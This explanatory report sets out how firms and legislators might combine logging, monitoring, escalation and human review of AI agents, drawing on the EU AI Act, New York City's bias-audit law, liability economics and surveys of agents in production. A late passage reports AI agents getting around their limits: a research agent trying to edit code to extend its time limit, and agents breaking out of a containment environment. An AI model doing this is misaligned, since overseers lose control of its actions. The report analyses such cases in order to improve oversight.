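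The rules for existing systems carry more risk. The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the new duties begin. Cooley, a law firm, explains that a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a model by then can keep selling others of the same type without meeting the new requirements. A provider therefore has a reason to release a system early and then leave its design alone. This could discourage safety improvements if they count as significant changes. Suppose a better approval screen would cost a provider $10,000 a year and prevent $30,000 a year in harm to the provider itself. The provider would normally build it. If the redesign also triggered $50,000 a year in compliance costs, the provider would lose $30,000 a year by building it. The compliance work might prevent further harm, but the provider won't count harm to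 other people. Systems intended for use by public bodies must comply by August 2030 even if nothing has changed.

The 2026 amendments also affect the problem in Laufer and colleagues' model, where the developer leaves safety to the specialist. If a firm turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must give the firm technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. Providers can now be fined for failing to cooperate. But a provider is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

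This exemption is reasonable for a provider that doesn't want such customers, but it also gives other providers an easy way to distance themselves from risky uses. A separate rule limits this problem by requiring firms that supply models or components for a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and access it needs. The Act therefore sets duties for both firms, in line with the model's recommendation, but the original developer may still be able to leave much of the work to others.

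### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, shows what can happen when a law requires only one practice. It applies to employers that use software to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must have checked the software for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in advance that it uses the software.

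The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and racial or ethnic groups. This is a kind of monitoring, although only once a year. The law doesn't require the employer to act on a bad result or have a person review the software's decisions. Other laws against discrimination still apply, so a bad result may have consequences, but only if someone uses it in a complaint or lawsuit.

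Few employers seem to have published the documents the law requires. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only software that plays a dominant part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider therefore can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

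Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and similarly concluded that the law defined its main terms so loosely that auditors, software vendors and employers could largely decide what it meant in practice.

The city didn't make up for this through enforcement. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for enforcing the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints but had received only two in about two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software, staff sent three-quarters of them to the wrong place.

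None of this work measured whether hiring became more or less fair, so it can't show whether the law reduced or increased discrimination. The law most likely did very little of either. A clean audit could reassure an employer enough to rely more on its software, but so few audits were published that any such effect was probably small. The fine for a first violation is at most $500. A small fine increased lateness at the Haifa day-care centres, but it displaced a habit of turning up on time, and employers had no comparable habit of publishing bias audits.

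The law may still leave employers that publish poor audit results worse off than those that publish nothing. Publishing a poor result gives rejected candidates evidence for a lawsuit, and an employer that doesn't publish is unlikely to be fined. Employers with the most biased software therefore have the most reason not to publish, so the published audits may make hiring software look fairer than it is.

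### Does required paperwork displace real safety work?

A company might also treat a required document as a substitute for reducing harm. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a vendor that sells an AI system to a customer. The vendor chooses how easy the system is to audit and how much to spend on preventing harm, and the customer chooses how closely to monitor it. A rule sets a minimum for how easy the system is to audit but not for spending on preventing harm.

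The vendor meets the minimum exactly, because making the system easier to audit would cost more and make penalties more likely. It also spends too little on preventing harm, because it pays a penalty only if someone can prove what went wrong. Customers monitor less when switching vendors would be expensive, since they can do little with what they learn.

In the paper's example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing to prevent it. With the documentation rule and customers who can't easily switch, the chance is 37%. Making it easier to switch lowers it to 27%, and adding strong rights for independent auditors lowers it to zero. According to the paper's formulas, audit rights that strong would eliminate harm even if switching remained hard, so the two reforms are substitutes in this example. With weaker audit rights, easier switching would still reduce harm.

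In this model, the documentation rule lowers the chance of harm even though it leads customers to monitor less. If the minimum is set to zero in the same formulas, customers monitor about 60% more because they have less information to start with, but the chance of harm rises from 37% to about 51%. This result comes from one set of invented numbers, and the model leaves out false assurance. If customers thought the paperwork proved that the system was safe, they might monitor much less than they do in the model.

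### Can one duty lead to the next?

The best argument for a partial mandate is that it can make a fuller one possible. Legislators can learn from mandatory incident reports which failures are common, and the European Commission gives early detection of risks as one aim of Article 73. Organizations that must keep logs will have records that monitoring software can use, and staff who know how to read them. Mandatory audits create a profession of people who sell auditing skills and so have a reason to argue for more audits.

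The American state laws partly follow this pattern. California's 2025 law relied on published frameworks and incident reports. Illinois added outside audits in 2026, and auditors can now check whether a company follows its published framework. This sequence doesn't prove that the first law caused the second, because public concern about AI was growing anyway.

The earlier example of a strict chain gives an idea of how much such effects would have to achieve. In that example, logging alone costs a firm $20,000 a year and all four practices together are worth $179,000 a year. Suppose a legislature requires logs now and has one chance, two years later, to require the rest. If it does, the full set operates for the next five years and is worth $895,000. If it doesn't, firms go on paying for logs that achieve nothing. Over seven years, requiring logs first pays off if it leads to the full set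 with a probability p that satisfies

895,000p − 100,000(1 − p) − 40,000 > 0

This works out to a little over 14%, assuming that the full set would never have become law otherwise. If it already had a 50% chance, the logging duty would need to raise that to about 59%. So a first step can be worthwhile even if the full set will probably never follow, but only if the step actually makes the full set more likely.

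A first law could also make later ones less likely. Legislators who have passed one law on AI may feel that they have dealt with the problem, and companies can point to the existing law when they oppose another. Even duties that a legislature has passed can be delayed, as happened in Europe. A legislature can reduce this risk by putting the later duties in the first law, along with dates and a plan for what happens if the standards aren't ready.

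The first duty should also produce useful information. Local Law 144 fell short here because employers who used hiring software but considered themselves exempt did not have to report it. The city could have learned how many employers had to comply from a register of all those using such software. A register would have cost less than an audit, and the city could have used it to decide whom to inspect.

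### Regulation and liability

A partial mandate works alongside existing law, and the most important part is often liability, the duty to pay for harm after an accident. The economists Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson made a well-known case for combining liability with regulation, which applies before an accident, in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990).

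Under negligence law, a firm pays only if a court decides it took too little care. Firms can't be sure how much care a court will require, so some take too little and others take too much. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson showed that safety regulation can correct some of these mistakes. They also found that when a government uses both negligence law and regulation, it should set a lower safety standard than if it relied on regulation alone.

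This differs from the advice of Laufer and colleagues, whose model shows a low standard doing damage, because nobody in their model pays for harm. The developer can therefore leave safety to the specialist without any risk to itself. A developer that might have to pay for accidents would have a reason to keep contributing to safety, so a modest mandate is safer where liability is strong.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson call regulation and liability complements because each can correct weaknesses in the other. That alone doesn't prove that the two satisfy the inequality used throughout this subject, but they do in the simple case of a logging mandate.

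Suppose a firm's agent causes $100,000 of harm a year to other people. The firm could spend $40,000 on trained reviewers, which would cut the harm to $20,000. Keeping a log would cost $5,000 and raise the chance that victims can prove what happened from 30% to 90%. The table shows what the firm would choose under each law, ignoring legal costs.

| Law | Does the firm pay for reviewers? | Total cost of harm and precautions | Saving compared with no law |
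|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | $100,000 | $0 |
| Logging mandate alone | No | $105,000 | −$5,000 |
| Liability alone | No | $100,000 | $0 |
| Both | Yes | $65,000 | $35,000 |

With liability but no log, reviewers would reduce the firm's expected payments by only $24,000, which is less than the reviewers cost. With both liability and a log, the reduction would be $72,000, so the firm would hire them. The two laws are complements, since $35,000 + $0 is more than −$5,000 + $0.

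The firm wouldn't keep the log voluntarily, because its own costs are $30,000 a year without a log and $63,000 with one. The increase comes from having to pay for more of the harm it causes. This is a strong argument for making logs compulsory even if the law requires nothing else. The argument depends on victims or courts being able to obtain the logs, and British Columbia's dispute with OpenAI shows that access isn't automatic.

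The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may strengthen the effect. It treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale from 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. But the directive compensates only individuals, so it wouldn't help a company that lost its customer database.

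### Which partial mandates risk harm?

A logging mandate is probably the safest of the four to pass alone. It may waste some money, but keeping logs gives a company little reason to take more risks, and the logs help investigators and courts. Laws that require companies to publish safety frameworks are similar. They are weak because a company can write an undemanding framework, but outsiders can at least hold the company to what it published.

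Mandatory incident reports carry more risk if monitoring is voluntary. The European time limits for reporting start when a firm becomes aware of an incident, so a firm that doesn't monitor may have nothing to report. Suppose monitoring costs a firm $20,000 a year and prevents $35,000 of its own losses. It also uncovers two incidents a year that the firm must report, at $10,000 each in lawyers' fees and lost business. Monitoring saved the firm a net $15,000 a year before the reporting law, but now it loses the firm $5,000. The firm therefore stops monitoring, and the harm it had been preventing returns.

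No known study has measured how often this happens, and most large developers have other reasons to monitor their agents. Still, a partial mandate could plausibly increase harm this way. The European Act reduces the risk by also requiring monitoring. A legislature that wants only a reporting law could make reporting less damaging to firms, for example by keeping reports confidential for a time, or impose heavier penalties for failing to report incidents that a firm should have noticed.

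The riskiest partial mandate allows a dangerous use of AI on condition that a person approves each decision. Ben Green's criticism of human oversight policies applies most strongly here, because the law may cause the risky use to grow. Suppose an agency automates 1,000 decisions a year without review, and a new law lets it automate 1,500 if a person approves each one. If reviewers prevent 14% of the harm, the harm from automated decisions rises by 29%, since 1.5 × 0.86 = 1.29. The net increase would be smaller, because officials would have made mistakes in the other 500 decisions too. If they would have caused as much harm per decision as the unreviewed AI, total harm would fall by 14%. The danger is also smaller for coding agents, because many developers already run them without approval prompts.

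Monitoring mandates fall between these cases. A firm that has to buy monitoring software but not respond to its alerts will mostly waste money. The law becomes dangerous if compliance earns the firm a safety certificate, protection from lawsuits, or anything else it can use to justify more risk. Protection from lawsuits could also remove the firm's main reason to pay for the missing practices. A legislature that can pass only part of the set should therefore avoid offering legal protection in return, at least until someone has shown that the part works by itself.

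## In what order should a firm deploying AI agents adopt them?

A firm should first check whether it can remove an agent's access to things the agent could damage, since that may make some of the oversight unnecessary. If its budget is limited, it should then usually apply all four practices to its riskiest agents before applying any one of them to every agent. Logging is a partial exception because it is fairly cheap and has some value by itself. The firm should next improve whichever stage loses the most cases, which it can identify only by testing the whole path from the log to the final decision.

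### All agents or a few?

Suppose a firm runs 100 equally risky agents, and each practice costs the same for every agent. For the same money, the firm could buy one practice for all 100 agents or all four practices for 25 of them. In the strict chain described earlier, one practice alone averts no harm and all four together avert 52%, so fully covering 25 agents averts about 13% (0.25 × 0.52) of the firm's total harm.

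Adopting all four practices on a quarter of the agents still averts more harm than adopting one practice on all of them when chance sometimes makes up for a missing practice. If chance does so 30% of the time for each missing practice, the four together avert nearly 14% of harm, compared with about 2% for the single practice. The single practice does better only if chance makes up for each missing practice more than about 70% of the time.

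With parallel barriers, the answer reverses, and it is better to apply one practice to every agent first. Suppose each practice independently catches 60% of harmful actions. One practice on every agent then prevents 60% of the total harm. All four practices on a quarter of the agents prevent 97% of the harm those agents would cause, but only 24% of the total.

Risk is rarely so even, though. The table adds a case in which the riskiest quarter of the agents causes 80% of the harm.

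| Harm from the riskiest quarter | Arrangement | Harm averted by one practice on all agents | Harm averted by all four on the riskiest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Strict chain | 0% | 13% |
| 25% | Parallel barriers | 60% | 24% |
| 80% | Strict chain | 0% | 41% |
| 80% | Parallel barriers | 60% | 78% |

With these parallel barriers, applying the full set of practices to a few agents is better once those agents cause more than about 62% of the harm. A firm whose risk is that concentrated doesn't need to know which arrangement it has, because applying the full set to its riskiest agents is better under both.

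A firm needs to know which agents are dangerous. The PocketOS agent was repairing a test environment, so ranking agents by their assigned tasks would have put it near the bottom of the list. Ranking them by what they can access, including any keys left in the company's files, would have put it near the top.

The cost of oversight doesn't always rise with the number of agents. An on-call engineer who can stop 25 agents can probably stop 100, so a firm that has built an escalation route for a few agents should open it to the rest. Extending logging to more agents also costs little. A sensible compromise is therefore to log every agent and apply the full set of oversight practices to the riskiest.

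Large companies often start by applying a written rule to the whole business. Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, studied a multinational with more than 50 business units. Its responsible AI charter applied to all of them, but in 2024 the company was still working out how to check compliance. The researchers found that units interpreted the charter differently and that accountability for risk was inconsistent. They didn't measure harm, so the charter may still have done some good. For their own assessment, they instead worked in waves, starting with algorithms that were high-risk or frequently used.

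### Which stage should come first?

Suppose a firm has all four practices. The log, the monitor and the escalation route each work at a rate of 0.9, but the reviewer stops only 0.2 of the harmful actions that arrive. The chain averts 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 14.6%, of harm.

| Change | Share of harm averted | Extra value if expected harm is $500,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | $0 |
| Perfect the log | 16.2% | $8,100 |
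| Perfect the log, the monitor and the escalation route | 20.0% | $27,100 |
| Raise the reviewer's rate from 0.2 to 0.4 | 29.2% | $72,900 |

Raising the reviewer's rate from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the harm averted, while perfecting the log increases it by only a ninth. Even perfecting all three of the other stages increases it by much less than doubling the reviewer's rate. The experiments on human review found a range of rates that includes 0.2.

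A firm should improve its weakest stage first only if doing so costs about as much as improving the others. If better review cost $80,000 a year, buying it would lose the firm $7,100, and a $5,000 upgrade to the log would be the better purchase. The order of purchases also affects what each is worth. Once the reviewer's rate is 0.4, perfecting the log is worth $16,200 a year, twice as much as before. A firm that rejected a $12,000 log upgrade should therefore reconsider it after improving review.

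Some ways to improve review are cheap. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that reviewers not benefit from approving the work, that firms drop output targets that discourage scrutiny, and that reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. The paper doesn't test these measures together, but a firm could try them for a few weeks before hiring anyone.

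A firm starting from nothing has no weakest stage, because every stage is missing. In a strict chain, the practices prevent no harm until the last one is in place, so the firm should add them in the order that costs least until then. Suppose a log costs $5,000 a year, an escalation route $10,000, a monitor $20,000 and trained reviewers $60,000, and the firm adds one each quarter. It spends $13,750 before the chain is complete if it starts with the cheapest and works up, compared with $57,500 if it starts with the most expensive and works down.

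Those prices are invented, but the resulting order is reasonable for other reasons too. A monitor needs a log to read, while staff and agents can use an escalation route before there is a monitor. The main exception is any practice that takes a long time to set up. If reviewers need six months of training, the training should start first even though it is expensive.

### What firms do now

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) has the best data on agents in use. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and collected survey answers about 86 agents in production or pilot use. In 68% of the systems for which respondents answered the question, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. People checked outputs for correctness in 74% of systems and AI judges did so in 52%, although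 only 31 respondents answered that question.

Every interviewed team that used an AI judge also used human reviewers. Two of these teams sent the judge's low-confidence cases to experts and checked a random sample of the confident ones. The random sample is a good idea because it gives people some chance of catching what the judge misses.

These firms seem to rely heavily on human review, which the experiments suggest is weak without support. But reviewing every few steps is different from approving hundreds of commands, and many of the reviewers were experts in the work. The sample came largely from the researchers' professional networks and from events for people who build agents, so it probably overrepresents careful teams. The ten-step figure may also be out of date, since agents can now work for much longer without help.

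ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT audit and security, polled more than 3,400 people in those and related fields about AI systems in general. Their answers are relevant to all four practices.

| Practice | What respondents said about their organization |
|---|---|
| Logging | 43% were highly confident that it could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it |
| Monitoring | 11% said people intervene only when alerted to a possible problem |
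| Escalation | 56% didn't know how quickly it could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 32% thought it would take an hour or less |
| Human review | 36% said people approve most AI actions beforehand, 26% said people review some afterwards, and 20% didn't know |

The biggest gap is in escalation. In ISACA's (2026) separate results for Europe, 59% of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt a system. Some may work in audit, and a colleague may know. But an escalation route is of little use to staff who don't know it exists. In the global poll, a fifth of respondents couldn't say who would be responsible if an AI system caused serious harm.

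Public disclosures have a similar pattern. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies. Of these, 40% reported that a board or committee oversees AI, but only 12.4% reported a policy to ensure that a person oversees AI systems. Companies mentioned policies and committees more often than escalation or monitoring. They may do more than they disclose, so these figures are weak evidence about practice.

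Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the share of businesses with no policy on responsible AI fell from 24% to 11% in a year. The most common obstacle to carrying out such policies was a lack of knowledge, which 59% mentioned, while 48% mentioned budget. This suggests many firms would gain more from training people than from buying another tool.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies and likewise found that toolkits and guidelines had spread while training and support from management lagged. Only two of the studies used controlled experiments, so researchers know a fair amount about what companies do but very little about which practices work. A firm that wants to know its weakest stage will mostly have to take its own measurements.

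### Measuring the whole path

The most direct method is to plant harmless actions that look dangerous and track each one through the system. At the rates in the earlier example, 100 planted actions would produce roughly the following results.

| Stage | Planted actions that get through this stage | Rate at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| The log records it | 90 | 90% |
| The monitor flags it | 81 | 90% |
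| The alert reaches the right person in time | 73 | 90% |
| The reviewer stops it | 15 | 21% |

A hundred tests give only a rough figure for the whole path, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 23%, but they clearly show which stage is weakest. If the monitor caught only a tenth of the actions, too few would reach the reviewer to measure that stage's performance, and the firm would have to plant some alerts directly in the reviewer's queue.

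Testing each stage separately and multiplying the results can give the wrong estimate of how many actions the whole process stops. Suppose a reviewer checks only what a monitor flags, and each catches half of the planted actions in separate tests. Multiplying gives an estimate of 25% stopped. But if both catch the same half, the reviewer stops everything the monitor flags, and the true figure is 50%. If the monitor catches only the actions the reviewer misses, the true figure is zero.

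*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls planted errors "canaries" and suggests giving reviewers who miss one a break, a change of task or retraining. Firms can also test the agent, for example by asking it to summarize a deleted file to see whether it admits that it can't. Between tests, they can watch for reviewers who take less and less time while approving just as much. The same paper warns that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge staff. Reviewers who know that their score depends on planted errors may also learn to look for little else.

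Escalation needs a timed test as well. A manager could raise a staged alert without warning, preferably at night or on a weekend, and measure how long it takes someone to stop the agent. Most of ISACA's respondents didn't know how long that would take, and could find out in an afternoon. The drill should run until the last copy of the agent stops, because that can happen days after someone answers the page, as it did at OpenAI.

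A more formal method comes from Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*. READY, a framework from the data company Scale AI, treats the agent, the people who review its work and the rule for choosing what they review as one system. The share of cases that the system gets right is

c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases that the firm accepts without review, a is the agent's success rate on those cases, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. The firm sets a target and uses one group of cases to find the cheapest rule that meets it. It then tests that rule on new cases, without adjusting it further.

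Chatrath and colleagues tried this with 16 agents on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Cases went to human review if the agent's stated confidence was low. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. Meeting a target of 76% required human review of 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 but only 29.6% with Sonnet 5, because Sonnet's confidence predicted its mistakes better than GPT-5.4's did. At $20 a review, Sonnet would save a hospital $1,920 per 1,000 cases compared with GPT-5.4.

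Chatrath and colleagues say that the success rate of review should be "a measured quantity or an explicit deployment assumption". No clinician reviewed any cases for this study, and they assumed a success rate of 90%, so no agent could score above 90%. They calculated the lowest review success rate at which each agent would still meet the target, which was 67.7% for Sonnet and 80.5% for GPT-5.4.

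The 90% assumption looks generous. Sonnet's results imply that it was right on roughly 46% of the cases it would have sent to people. For 90% of them to end up right, reviewers would have to fix about four in five of its errors without changing any correct answers to wrong ones. If they fixed only 39% of the errors, as the programmers in the silent-defect study did, about two-thirds of these cases would end up right, which is almost exactly the minimum that Sonnet needs. Clinicians may well do better than programmers reviewing unfamiliar code, but a hospital should find out whether its own do before it relies on the result, and READY gives it a specific number to check.

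### The cost of changing over

Even the right changes can make performance worse before it improves, a pattern economists call a J-curve. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) attributes part of the dip to measurement. Firms that adopt a major new technology also invest heavily in things like training and new routines, which official statistics largely omit. Productivity growth therefore looks too low in the early years and too high later, when those investments pay off.

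Adopting AI can also lower a firm's productivity at first. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, found in census surveys of American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021 that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with 1.33% lower productivity in the short run. A method designed to isolate the causal effect gave a loss of about 44%, but that estimate applies only to businesses on the margin of adopting AI, and the researchers don't consider it typical. Early adopters that survived grew faster on average over the following years.

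Older plants lost the most, and the disappearance of structured management practices that had worked before could explain about half of their loss. This study was about adopting AI, not overseeing it, and most of the technology was very different from today's agents. Still, it suggests that, as a precaution, engineers who already read an agent's commands out of habit should keep doing so until the new system has passed its tests.

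A firm also needs enough money and patience to last until the practices pay off. In the earlier strict-chain example, the full set costs $80,000 a year and prevents about $259,000 of harm a year. Suppose the changeover costs another $100,000 in training and lost time, and the practices do nothing for the first six months. By then the firm has lost $140,000 without reducing incidents, and it won't break even until about month 15 or 16. Starting with a quarter of the agents would cut the early loss to about $35,000 if all the costs shrank in proportion.

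Planted actions show whether the new practices are working sooner than incidents do. If reviewers stopped 15% of planted actions at the start and now stop 40%, the practices are working even though the accounts look bad. If reviewers still stop only 15%, the firm has a reason to abandon the practices that doesn't depend on how many incidents happened by chance.

### Narrower permissions, reversible actions or no agent

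Many firms avoid some of these costs by limiting what their agents can do. Teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues described several methods. One agent that investigates software faults can read production systems but not change them, so it writes a report for an engineer. Others work in a sandbox, and their changes go live only after automatic checks. Some can reach a system only through a layer that hides the system's details, and others have the same access rights as the person using them.

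Such limits take effect immediately and work without anyone watching, so they protect far better than an alert against a nine-second deletion. They can also make fuller oversight not worth its cost. Suppose narrower permissions cut a firm's expected harm from $500,000 a year to $100,000. Adding all four practices would then avert about $52,000 of the remaining harm but cost $80,000, a net loss of $28,000. In this example, the full set is worth adding only if the remaining harm is more than about $154,000. Permissions and oversight are substitutes here, and a firm should usually settle permissions first so that it doesn't pay to watch for things an agent can't do.

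Permissions also have limits. An agent that can only read may still leak what it reads, and 69% of the systems in the survey handled confidential data. Limiting an agent to its user's access rights doesn't help much if the user can delete the database. Firms can also be wrong about what they have allowed. PocketOS, for example, misjudged what an agent could do with a token meant for managing web domains.

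Agents also sometimes get around limits. Passi and Singh describe the AI Scientist, a research agent that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. OpenAI's ExploitGym agents broke out of the environment meant to contain them. A firm therefore needs some monitoring of the limits themselves, even if it decides against watching everything else.

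Making actions reversible, by contrast, tends to make oversight more valuable. A delay like Railway's gives an engineer time to act on an alert, and the alert makes someone more likely to notice the damage before the delay runs out. Delays and alerts are therefore complements, unless the damage is so obvious that customers report it first. But a firm can't take back a leaked file and may never recover a payment to a fraudster, so it should still require approval for actions like these.

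The last option is not to deploy the agent. The table compares four choices for agents that would earn a firm different amounts before counting any harm. It assumes that narrower permissions cost the firm 40% of the agent's value and cut harm to $100,000 a year.

| Choice | Agent worth $150,000 a year | Agent worth $400,000 | Agent worth $800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't deploy | $0 | $0 | $0 |
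| Broad permissions, no oversight | −$350,000 | −$100,000 | $300,000 |
| Narrow permissions, no oversight | −$10,000 | $140,000 | $380,000 |
| Broad permissions, all four practices | −$171,000 | $79,000 | $479,000 |

The firm should not deploy the first agent, should restrict the second, and should fully oversee the third. Full oversight with broad permissions is the best choice only for agents worth more than about $550,000 a year, because even full oversight fails to prevent almost half the harm.

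These figures include only the firm's own losses. If the third agent also did equal damage to customers, and the firm counted that too, the agent would be worth $280,000 with narrow permissions and $238,000 with full oversight. Narrow permissions would then be the better choice, at least until the firm improved its weakest stage.
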